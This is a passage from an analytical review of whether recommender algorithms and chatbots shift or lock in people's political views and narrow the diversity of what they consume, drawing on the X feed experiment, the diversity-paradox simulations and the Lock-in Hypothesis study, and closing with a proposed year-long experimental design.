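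Neither switch changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (the estimates were −0.004 and +0.002 standard deviations). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change much in a few weeks. Immediate reactions change more easily. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found, using data from February 2023, that tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side than the most recent tweets did. Evidently, seven weeks of such reactions need not produce a lasting dislike.

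### The accounts people kept following

To find out why switching off the algorithm had so little effect, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what people saw and whom they followed. At the first survey, 784 participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and 599 ran it at the second. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. It raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and barely changed the share of liberal posts.

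The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the difference is about ten people. The algorithm did not detectably change how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed. Switching it off did not lead people to unfollow conservative accounts.

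The most direct evidence that an effect remains comes from the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. The extension saved both feeds regardless of which one a person was using, so it recorded what these people would have seen if they had switched back that day. Conservative accounts supplied about 24% of the posts in their chronological feeds, compared with about 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

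For any one user, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one added only about 3 conservative posts per 100. The accounts people had chosen to follow may therefore have changed their feeds more than the algorithm's selection did. That comparison is uncertain because the 9-point estimate has a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5. If a quarter of the 599 people who ran the extension at the end had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, that estimate is based on about 150 people.

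The algorithm changed what people would see after it was switched off, at least on the first day. Because a follow stays in place until the user removes it, this change could last longer than on YouTube, where about 30 moderate videos cleared the effects of a far-right viewing history from the sidebar. It is less certain that the follows kept people's views from changing back. People may have followed conservative activists because their views had already moved to the right, in which case the follows resulted from the change and did not sustain it. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly change whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues say only that the followed accounts help to explain the asymmetry. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one author's university, says without that qualification that they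 explain it.

Four outside experts commented on the experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Those who assessed its quality all thought it was rigorous, but the experts interpreted the mechanism differently. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, thought the experiment's most significant contribution was probably the idea that early exposure changes whom people follow. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thought the algorithm worked by amplifying engaging content, which happened to be conservative, rather than by persuading people directly. The experiment can't settle whether he is right, because people switched to the algorithm got more engaging posts and more conservative posts at the same time.

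### Lock-in, slow fading or different people

Nature Asia (2026) says in a press release about the experiment that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". No participant had the algorithm both switched on and switched off, so Gauthier and colleagues had to infer persistence by comparing two groups. This inference works only if both groups would respond in the same way.

The experiment could have found an effect of 0.12 from switching the algorithm on and none from switching it off, even without lock-in, if the two groups respond to it differently. People who chose the chronological feed might be sensitive to what the algorithm shows them, so their views would move by 0.12 while it is on and move back as soon as it is off. People who stayed with the default might hardly notice the political posts in their feeds, so switching it on or off would not change their views.

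The two sets of people did differ in ways the survey could measure. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older and whiter on average, more likely to have a college education (63% compared with 56%), and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each set to resemble the other and got similar results. They also used people's characteristics to predict who would choose the chronological feed, and found that the likely choosers did not respond differently from anyone else. These checks make an explanation based on age or education unlikely, but they can't exclude one based on personality. Gauthier and colleagues mention that a desire for control could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

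Most people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, since it was the default. If its influence were permanent, they should still have been under some of it when the experiment began. The experiment therefore did not measure the effect of using a recommender for the first time. It also doesn't rule out lock-in, because the algorithm and the news had both changed over the years. The random group that Twitter kept on its old timeline from 2016 would have been better for studying first-time use. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to study which politicians and news sources the algorithm amplified, not what the people in the group believed.

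Even if the two sets of people were alike, the effect could be fading too slowly to detect in seven weeks. Suppose the algorithmic feed had made the people who started on it 0.124 standard deviations more conservative, and half of this effect would disappear within a year of switching off. After seven weeks they would have lost about 9% of it, or 0.01, far too little for the experiment to detect. Faster fading is harder to reconcile with the results, because the confidence interval for switching off excludes a move back of more than about 0.03. If the initial effect was 0.124, half of it would therefore take at least four months to disappear.

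Some effects of a feed fade much sooner. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds for a week, and the resulting changes in anger and sadness were no longer detectable afterwards. Views on policy might last longer than moods, but how much longer is unknown. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the effect on X could intensify or weaken in the long term.

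The results from X are still a good reason to read the Meta experiment more cautiously. Like Guess and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they switched the algorithm off, but they did find one when they switched it on. Nobody has tested switching it on at Facebook, so Facebook's algorithm may have shifted views that then stayed shifted, or it may never have shifted them. The proposed mechanism may also be weaker on Facebook. Much of the feed there comes from friends, whom people often know from elsewhere, so a recommender may have less influence over whose posts they go on seeing.

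### Conservative posts for both parties

A lasting effect isn't necessarily a narrowing one. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%, whereas an algorithm that built a bubble around each user's existing views would have lowered it. For Republicans and independents together, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

By the entropy measure, this raised the variety of the political posts Democrats saw from 0.30 to 0.45 bits and left the variety for the other group almost unchanged. As the diffusion account predicts, the algorithm showed people viewpoints that were mostly missing from the accounts they had chosen, though mainly in one direction. Activists were an exception, because the algorithm promoted those from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side in both groups.

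Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for the change in views, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The experiment was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the algorithm showed conservative posts to everyone but persuaded mainly people who were already open to them. It could therefore have reinforced conservatives' existing views while changing those of independents.

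Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats' replies to posts that clash with their values could set off a feedback loop that keeps such posts coming. This runaway loop would move what they see further from their own views. The data fit this idea, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the replies cause the increase in such posts.

X's tilt to the right may not exist elsewhere, or even on X today. Under the platform's previous owners, the algorithm already amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries that *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* covered. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in one country in the summer of 2023, about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. Quattrociocchi thinks ranking for engagement could favour other political views where those attract the most attention.

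### Leaving the platform altogether

If the accounts people follow prolong an algorithm's influence, leaving the platform should reduce that influence more than changing the feed does. In some experiments, researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that followed accounts may explain why deactivation had political effects when switching to a chronological feed did not.

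In the first of these experiments, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated became less polarized in their political views and learned less about the news. After the payments ended, they still used Facebook less than the control group did.

The second experiment, part of the Meta project, was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about 27% of them to deactivate for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and paid the rest to do so for only the first of those weeks. Leaving Facebook may have reduced self-reported votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' preset significance threshold. The estimated effects on affective and issue polarization were close to zero.

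These results only partly support the followed-accounts explanation. The possible effect on votes is in the direction it predicts, since X's algorithm had moved people towards Trump's side. But the larger deactivation experiment did not reproduce the fall in polarization found in 2018, and its polarization result matches that of the chronological-feed experiment from the same election. Both deactivation experiments also removed much more than the accounts a recommender had led people to follow. Someone who leaves Facebook also stops seeing friends' posts, local groups and advertisements, and fills the time with something else, perhaps television news. Even if the political effect were large, we could not tell which of these changes had caused it.

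## Whether recommenders spread viewpoints or make everyone's diet alike

If an app introduces all its users to the same new subject, each person sees more variety, but their feeds also become more alike. A study that measures only the variety within each person's feed will miss this growing similarity. To detect it, researchers have to compare people's feeds with each other and combine them across the population.

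### How wider diets can become more alike

Suppose four people each watch ten videos a month, all on one favourite subject. The app then starts recommending football to all of them, and soon six of each person's ten videos are about football.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 cooking | 4 cooking, 6 football |
| Dan | 10 politics | 4 politics, 6 football |
| Mia | 10 gardening | 4 gardening, 6 football |
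| Sam | 10 chess | 4 chess, 6 football |
| Variety of each person's viewing | 0 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Concentration of everyone's viewing | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The variety score is the entropy measure already used for Dan's feed, worked out separately for each person. The concentration score is the Gini coefficient, which economists also use to measure inequality of wealth. If $s_i$ is the total number of views for subject $i$, $n$ the number of subjects and $\bar{s}$ the average number of views per subject, then

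$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|s_i-s_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{s}}$$

The score is 0 if every subject gets the same number of views and close to 1 if one of many subjects gets nearly all of them. Before the change, four subjects have 10 views each and football has 0. Football differs from each of the others by 10, and the formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 80. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 8 = 400, which gives a score of 0.2. Afterwards, the four subjects have 4 views each and football has 24. The numerator rises to 160 while the denominator stays the same, so the score is 0.4.

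Diets can widen without converging like this. If the app had recommended politics to Ruth, gardening to Dan, chess to Mia and cooking to Sam, each person would have gained just as much variety, and the Gini coefficient would have stayed at 0.2.

But the Gini coefficient doesn't compare people with each other. It would be 0 if all four watched two videos on each of the five subjects, even though their diets would be identical. Researchers therefore also use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of subjects both people watch by the number that at least one of them watches. When football arrives, the index rises from 0 to 1/3 for any two of these people.

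Similar diets aren't necessarily bad for political belief. If everyone in a country read the same even mix of left-wing and right-wing news, nobody would be in a filter bubble, and they would have the shared experiences that Sunstein thought a democracy needs. Convergence is a problem when people converge on narrow or false material.

### Bestsellers and the baseline

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, which the journal *Management Science* published in 2009, showed how recommendations could concentrate sales. In their simplest model, a group of similar customers chooses between a white product and a black one. Without recommendations, each customer picks white with probability $p$. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more within the group, and customers accept the recommendation with probability $r$. The chance that the next customer buys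 white is then

$$p(1-r)+r \quad\text{if white is ahead,}\qquad p(1-r) \quad\text{if black is ahead.}$$

If 90% of customers would choose white without a recommendation and a quarter of them follow the recommendation, white's share settles at 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.25, or about 93%. If only 55% would choose white and three-quarters follow the recommendation, white ends up with 89% of sales if it gets ahead and 14% if black does. Luck in the first few sales can decide which color gets ahead. Nobody's taste changes in this model, so if the shop removed the recommendations, customers in the second case would go back to buying white 55% of the time.

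Recommendations can also reduce concentration. If 70% of customers prefer white and half accept recommendations, black may get ahead by chance and settle at 65% of sales, slightly less than the 70% that white would have had without a recommender.

Real shops have many products and many groups of customers, so Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated working recommenders. They found that each customer's purchases could become more varied while total sales became more concentrated. The recommenders pushed people towards products that were new to them, but often pushed similar people towards the same ones. A system that relies on past sales also can't recommend something hardly anyone has bought, however much a customer would like it. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (Slee, 2009) used the simulation result to answer people who say Netflix has shown them films they had never heard of.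 They may be right about their own viewing, but that doesn't mean the whole audience is watching a wider range of films.

A randomized experiment with 1.1 million users of a North American retailer supports the prediction about total sales. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) found that "customers who bought this also bought" recommenders reduced the diversity of sales compared with no recommendations. Recommenders based on purchases reduced it more than those based on page views.

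In an experiment on Spotify, Holtz and colleagues gave some users podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, while a control group got the podcasts most popular among people of similar demographics (*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, 2020). Personalisation made each user's podcast listening less varied on average, but increased the variety across all users. It also seemed to affect what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed.

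The two results are compatible because the experiments used different baselines. Fleder and Hosanagar had pointed out that recommendations based on sales can concentrate demand more than having no recommendations, but less than a bestseller list. Netflix's viewing model likewise predicts that replacing its personalised recommendations with a popularity-based system would reduce the diversity of what people watch. So whether a recommender makes people more alike depends partly on what the platform would otherwise have shown them.

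### Two simulated years of shopping and music

Fleder and Hosanagar's findings became known as the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reproduced the paradox with Amazon data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, but reinterpreted it a few months later in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*.

The later simulation starts from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers between 2018 and 2020 and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm between 2006 and 2008. It uses only implicit feedback, meaning what people bought or played rather than how they rated it. The first six months of data train and test the recommender. Simulated users then replace the real ones for two years, each consuming as many items each day as the real person did.

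The adoption rate is how often users follow recommendations. At a rate of 0.2, a user picks from the recommender's top 20 items one time in five and otherwise chooses independently. The independent choices come from generally popular items (40%), the user's own past favourites (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%). At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the new choices, including those its own suggestions produced. Barlacchi and colleagues ran this loop with eight recommenders and five adoption rates, from 0 to 1.

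At the end of the two years, individual diets were generally more varied when adoption was higher, slightly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. Higher adoption also concentrated total demand on Amazon. With the most extreme algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the similarity between customers. On Last.fm, total listening changed much less, and one simple algorithm, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, made both individual and collective listening more varied at full adoption.

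Individual variety also fell from month to month at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory, because the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

That conclusion is doubtful because one of the adoption rates is zero, meaning nobody follows a recommendation. If variety also falls at that rate, something other than the recommender must be causing the decline. The likely cause is the simulated users' own habit of returning to past favourites. The recommender's effect is the difference between people who follow it and people who don't at the same point in time, and that comparison mostly shows wider individual diets among those who follow it.

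The measure may account for some of the fall. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate each user's Gini coefficient from their whole history. Suppose Ruth buys coffee every month, tea every three months and light bulbs every six, and buys all three in January. Her January score is 0, which means her purchases are perfectly even. By December she has bought coffee 12 times, tea four times and bulbs twice, and her score has risen to 0.37. Her habits haven't changed, but her purchases look less varied because the differences in how often she buys each item add up over time. The formula also leaves out items a person has never tried, so a listener who plays only one artist scores 0.

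Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), ran another simulation with repeated retraining, using data on films, music and consumer products. Some algorithms became less diverse and more biased towards popular items over time. Reordering recommendations to favour less popular items, or to match each user's past mix of popular and obscure ones, could have a lasting benefit. The simulated users always picked one of the system's 30 suggestions at random, so the results show what retraining does when people have no tastes of their own.

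All these studies concern products and entertainment. People who buy the same coffee may hold different opinions, so a rise in the Gini coefficient for sales isn't evidence that beliefs are converging.

### More outlets and more viewpoints

For news, the best evidence that intermediaries such as social media and news portals broaden people's diets comes from browsing records. A 2020 study by Michael Scharkow and colleagues found that people who used intermediaries had more varied news diets. It also found that the same person tended to visit a wider range of news sources at times when they used intermediaries more. This rules out the simplest form of preference sorting, in which people who like varied news also happen to like Facebook. But events could still affect both, such as an election that sends people to Facebook and to more news sites in the same week.

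*More diverse, more politically varied* (2021), by Richard Fletcher, Antonis Kalogeropoulos and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, used British browsing data to compare direct visits to news sites with visits through search engines, social media and aggregators. People who used the indirect routes had more diverse sets of news outlets, but partisan outlets were also more prominent in those sets.

More outlets can therefore mean more viewpoints, or more versions of the same one. Suppose Dan reads one conservative newspaper, and Facebook then leads him to four more conservative ones, so that he reads all five equally often. The entropy of his outlets rises from 0 to 2.32 bits, while the entropy of their politics stays at 0. Someone who reads only one newspaper may also see several viewpoints, if it publishes columnists from several parties. Counting outlets therefore doesn't measure the range of viewpoints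 a person reads, and giving each outlet a political score doesn't either if its articles vary. Researchers would have to classify the arguments in the articles people read.

People can also see more opposing views while what they read grows further apart. Flaxman, Goel and Rao found both effects in their American browsing data from 2013. When people reached articles through social networks or search engines, the average political distance between readers was larger than when they went to news sites directly, but they also read more from the side they liked less. This is possible if direct visits mostly go to outlets near the centre. Suppose Dan and Mia both read a centrist newspaper's home page. On social media, Dan reads seven conservative articles for every three liberal ones, and Mia reads the opposite mix. Each now sees material from the other side, but their reading is less alike than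 when they both read the centrist paper.

Preference sorting and diffusion can both contribute to this pattern. The intermediary shows Dan liberal articles he wouldn't have looked for, but he may still see more conservative articles than liberal ones because of his tastes or the ranking.

### The loop through producers

So far this section has assumed a fixed supply of articles and videos. But if producers learn from ranking what spreads, as Clementson argues, the supply changes for everyone, including people who never use a ranked feed.

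Suppose 10% of political posts are angry, and ranking gives an angry post one and a half times as many views as a calm one. Producers copy what gets seen, so each month's mix of new posts matches the previous month's mix of views. The ratio of angry to calm posts starts at 1 to 9 and grows by half every month, so after six months 56% of posts are angry. This happens even though neither readers' tastes nor the ranking formula has changed.

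An experiment at that point would measure only a small part of the effect. A chronological feed would have 56% angry content and a ranked one about 66%, so researchers would attribute ten percentage points to ranking. But if ranking had never been introduced, both feeds would still have 10% angry content. This is one way to reconcile weak results from experiments on individual users with a large change in public debate. Clementson makes this argument about misinformation.

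The numbers are invented, and real producers have reasons to resist the trend. A newspaper may care about its reputation, and readers may tire of angry posts once there are too many. But there is some evidence that producers do respond to recommenders. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents about a 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and reshares. A Polish political party had told Facebook that, because of the change, its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. One party's account doesn't show how common such shifts were.

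Kevin Munger, in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further than Clementson and argues that audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. But his claim includes some feedback that producers would get without a recommender, since audiences also like, share and comment on posts in chronological feeds.

### The same loop with one language model

A chatbot can both rank and produce content, since it learns from people and then writes what they read. Millions of people also talk to much the same model, whereas a personalised feed differs from user to user. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and models will eventually lead people to converge on false beliefs that are hard to change. Like Formation Research, they use "lock-in" broadly, for any set of beliefs that becomes dominant and persistent.

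The paper's formal model has one language model and $N-1$ users, all estimating the same unknown number. Each participant takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step. Users also receive the language model's estimate, and the language model receives theirs. Participants give more weight to more confident estimates, but the language model counts each user's confidence at a fraction $\lambda_1$ of its stated value, and users count the language model's at a fraction $\lambda_2$.

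The trouble is double counting. Ruth tells the chatbot what she thinks, the chatbot includes this in its answer, and she treats the answer as independent support for her view. She comes back more confident, and the chatbot learns from that too. On each round trip, the amount of recycled confidence is multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.09, the product of the number of users and the two trust levels is 0.81. Recycled confidence fades, and everyone eventually reaches the right answer. If both trust levels are 0.11, the product is 1.21, so recycled confidence grows by 21% on each round trip, while fresh evidence arrives only at a steady rate. The errors in the early measurements then stay in everyone's estimate permanently, and people become ever more certain of that estimate.

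Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the estimates never settle on the true value, though they may settle close to it. If a hundred people make independent errors in their early measurements, those errors mostly cancel out, and the shared estimate might be off by only about a tenth as much as a typical individual's first guess. The result is more worrying if the errors aren't independent, for instance because everyone starts with the same prejudice.

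The threshold also depends on trust staying the same as the population grows. With a million users, even tiny amounts of trust would push the product above 1, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give each person's view less weight in a larger group. They also acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that language models don't learn from people, could move beliefs back towards the truth.

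They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit forum on four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. An "authority", played by the same language model, read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents updated their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9.

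The formal model doesn't explain why the opinions became extreme. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started with an average near 0.5, so pooling them should have produced agreement near the middle, but they ended around 0.9. GPT-4.1-Nano may have been biased toward one side of the question, or its summaries may have been more decisive than the opinions they described. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, and such evidence might have stopped the convergence.

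### What happened when ChatGPT's models changed

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT models. Their version contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed repetitive messages that seemed to come from automated programs, extracted the concepts mentioned in the rest, and arranged these concepts in a tree with related ones on nearby branches.

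To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. If $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ the number in that branch, the score is

$$D = 1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair fell within a branch of 1,000 concepts, the ratio would be 1,000 and the score would be 0.5. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and a score of 0 means they are all the same. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

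The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The evidence for a loop comes mainly from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Qiu and colleagues looked for a sudden bend in the trend at each date, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three dates they could test.

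Qiu and colleagues also examined the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for the person, time and other factors. Estimated diversity declined on all six measures after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, with P values of about 0.03. The main measure had a P value of 0.07. Because the six measures overlap and the researchers tested all of them, this is weak evidence that individual users' diversity fell.

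### Other reasons the conversations might have narrowed

Another possible explanation is that the mix of users changed. For example, a chatbot might have 100 users who each spend 20% of their conversations on writing tasks. If another 100 people join and each spends 60% on writing, the overall share rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found this pattern in Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed 11,905 users between April and September 2024 and compared them with a sample of all conversations. Across the population, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less. Most of the shift came from new users, whose habits differed from those of earlier ones.

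WildChat's mix of tasks changed even more. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed a later and larger version of the collection and found that text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of tasks between March 2023 and August 2024. Someone asking about the causes of a war may mention many political and religious ideas, while someone requesting the next chapter of a story may keep returning to a few. A large shift from questions to writing could therefore change the diversity score even if chatbots had no effect on belief.

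A gradual change in users or tasks wouldn't explain a sudden bend in the trend on the day the website changed models. But a new model could change who uses the site and what they ask for. If it writes better stories, people who want stories may arrive that week, and existing users may ask for more of them. Qiu and colleagues tried to address the arrival of new users by following individual users, but their results were weakest there. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so one "user" may be a household, and one person may appear as several users.

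The second possibility is harder to exclude, because new versions of a model differ in many ways at once. The Lock-in Hypothesis requires the new version to absorb users' earlier beliefs and then reinforce them. But a drop in diversity after an update could come from a change in the model's style, abilities or willingness to discuss politics, rather than from its training data. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomized experiments.

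People may also settle into routines. In the Copilot data, the number of kinds of task and subject each user pursued fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their active days. Hicke and Tomlinson describe this as a move from exploration to exploitation, in which people stop experimenting and keep to the uses they prefer. Someone who tries a chatbot for recipes, poems and tax advice, and then uses it only for recipes, has a narrower history, but not because the chatbot has learned anything from its users. In WildChat, however, less active users tried more kinds of task over time.

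Finally, the diversity score measures what people type, which may have little to do with what they believe. If Mia asks for fifty scenes about the same fictional priest, her messages will contain a narrow set of religious ideas, but her own religious views may not have changed.

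## Measurements that would separate the explanations

People's chatbot messages are a poor guide to their beliefs, and their clicks are not much better. To separate the explanations, a study would have to record what the same people see, choose and believe, starting before the recommender has learned anything about them. Suppose the company behind Ruth's video app agrees to host such a study for a year. New users answer a survey and pick twenty accounts to follow, so the researchers know their tastes before any recommendation can affect them. The app then randomly gives each user either a personalised feed or a plain one that shows videos from the accounts they follow in chronological order.

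The researchers would publish their predictions in advance, so that nobody could decide afterwards what a result meant. In the table, "stable amplification" means a feedback loop that exaggerates existing tastes up to a limit.

| Measurement | Preference sorting | Stable amplification | Runaway loop | Lock-in | Diffusion of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the personalised feed shows | The mix people choose for themselves | More of what they already like, up to a limit | A more lopsided mix every month | No prediction | More views missing from their own choices |
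| Choices when everyone gets the same options | Same with either feed | Existing leanings somewhat stronger | Leanings strengthen every month | No prediction | Same, or more interest in unfamiliar views |
| Gap between users who began alike | Stays small | Stays small | Keeps growing | No prediction | Stays small or shrinks |
| After personalisation ends | Nothing to undo | The difference fades | The difference stops growing, then fades | The difference remains | Exposure narrows again |
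| Choices on other sites and apps | Same in every group | Small difference | Growing difference | Difference outlasts personalisation | More visits to unfamiliar sources |
| Survey answers | Same in every group | Beliefs slightly stronger | Beliefs strengthen every month | Changes outlast personalisation | Better knowledge of opposing reasons |

More than one explanation can be right. Lock-in concerns only what remains after personalisation ends, so it can follow amplification, a runaway loop or diffusion. A loop can also run entirely inside the software, which would change the feeds but not the survey answers.

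The best sign of a runaway feedback loop is that users who began alike drift apart. If the loop moves half the users to the left and half equally far to the right, the average stays the same, so comparing averages would show no effect. Researchers should match people who gave the same answers at sign-up and measure whether they drift further apart with the personalised feed than with the plain one.

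Even then, a slow stable loop looks much like a runaway one at first. Under the rule for Ruth's interest in politics, a loop levels off if $a+b$ is 0.99 but never does if it is 1.01. Suppose each step takes a week. The recommender's effect grows 88% as much in the second three months as in the first if the loop is stable, and 114% as much if it is runaway. After six months the stable loop has covered only 23% of the distance to its limit, so researchers running a short study could easily mistake one for the other.

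### A few random slots in every feed

In both feeds, the app fills one slot in fifty with a video drawn at random from a shared pool. Someone who scrolls past 200 videos a day would see about 120 of these in a month.

The lottery varies exposure independently of taste. If Ruth gets an election debate and a similar user gets a cooking lesson, a difference in what such pairs choose next must come from the videos, as in the urn example. The odds of every draw are also known, which is unusual. Athey and colleagues report that calculating the odds for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation and that companies don't routinely log them.

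The same slots measure taste. Everyone is offered videos from the same pool, so if users with the personalised feed open more political videos from it, the difference can't be explained by what they were offered.

Too many random slots would stop the runaway loop that the study is meant to detect. Suppose the loop has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.11$, for a total of 1.01. If a tenth of the feed is random, $b$ falls to 0.099 and the total falls below 1, to 0.999. If only one slot in fifty is random, the total is still 1.008. Researchers who want to test a larger share of random videos should therefore do so in a separate group.

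Outside researchers could fill random slots without the company's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to run experiments in which a browser extension captures a feed and reorders, edits or adds posts before the user sees it. But some of the later steps require erasing what the platform has learned about a user, which an extension can't do.

### Always off, always on, and on then off

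The new users are randomly assigned to three main groups. One gets the plain feed for the whole year, another gets the personalised feed for the whole year, and the third gets the personalised feed for six months and then the plain feed for six.

Gauthier and colleagues had to infer persistence on X from two sets of people who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, whereas here the same people gain the recommender and then lose it. Suppose that after six months, both groups with the personalised feed are 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than the group without it. If the on-then-off group is still 0.12 more conservative at the end of the year, the effect has locked in for at least six months. A fall to 0.06 would mean that half of the effect disappears in six months, and a fall to zero would mean that no measurable effect has lasted.

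When a difference between the groups closes, the explanation depends on which group changed. If Ruth's new interest in politics fades after the switch, the recommender was sustaining it. If she keeps the interest and users with the plain feed gradually develop it too, the recommender probably helped her discover it sooner than she would have alone. The monthly surveys and the random slots would show which happened.

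An adult who opens a new account may have spent years on TikTok, so the study measures what this app adds to that history. Using a feed of the most popular videos as the baseline, instead of the plain feed, could also change the result for variety.

### Resetting the profile and the follow list

A change that outlasts the recommender could persist in the profile the app has learned, the list of accounts the person follows, or the person themselves. To find out which, researchers could take users who have had the personalised feed for six months and leave it on for all of them. They would erase the learned profile for a random half and, independently, restore the original follow list for a random half, producing four groups.

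Suppose conservative videos made up 30% of Dan's feed when he joined and 50% after six months. The table gives invented figures for people like him on the day after the resets.

| | Keeps current follow list | Gets original follow list back |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps learned profile** | 50% | 35% |
| **Gets a blank profile** | 45% | 30% |

In this example, the follow list accounts for 15 points of the change and the profile for 5. But either one could also preserve the change after the other is reset. The recommender might use the profile to keep showing Dan accounts he no longer follows, or use his follow list to quickly rebuild a blank profile. Each reset would then have little effect alone, while the two together would return the feed to 30%. A researcher who tried only one reset would wrongly conclude that Dan himself had changed.

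The day after both resets, the feed can't reflect any change in Dan, because the app has no data yet on what he chooses. The researchers therefore watch how his feed develops and compare it with the feeds of a fourth group of new users, who had the plain feed for six months and are now getting the personalised one for the first time. Both groups start with blank profiles and the follow lists they chose at sign-up. If feeds like Dan's return to 50% in two weeks while the fourth group's take two months to reach it, something about the people in Dan's group has changed.

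Both resets are difficult in practice. A blank profile must leave out Dan's viewing history and anything else that would let the app recognise him, but what the app has learned from other people like him will remain. Deleting accounts from someone's follow list would be intrusive, so the app could instead hide the newer ones, let users restore any they miss, and count how often they do. Someone who searches for a hidden commentator within a day clearly wants to see that commentator.

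Two studies have already done parts of this. The YouTube study used bots to measure how fast a learned profile changes, and the X study used follow lists to show what people carried into a chronological feed. Neither tested every combination of the two resets on real people.

### Choices on other apps and answers to a survey

People who lose one recommender may turn to another. When Instagram users got a chronological feed in 2020, some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Volunteers in the new study would therefore share records of the sites and apps they use. If the groups differed only slightly, these records would help show whether that was because the plain-feed group got its recommendations elsewhere.

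To test whether a taste extends beyond the app, the researchers could compare these records with what people choose when offered a free subscription to one of ten magazines after six months. If Ruth watches a lot of politics in the app but picks a cookery magazine, the app may have changed her habits there without changing her wider interests.

The survey has to cover beliefs, knowledge of opposing reasons and trust in outside sources. For beliefs, the researchers can repeat the policy questions from sign-up. To test knowledge, they can ask participants to write the best case for the other side. People on that side, who aren't told who wrote each case, then judge whether it states their reasons fairly. To test trust, the researchers can show everyone the same true statement, randomly attribute it to a source from the participant's own side or the other side, and compare how many people believe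 it in each group.

| | Believes true statements from outside sources | Rejects them because of the source |
|---|---|---|
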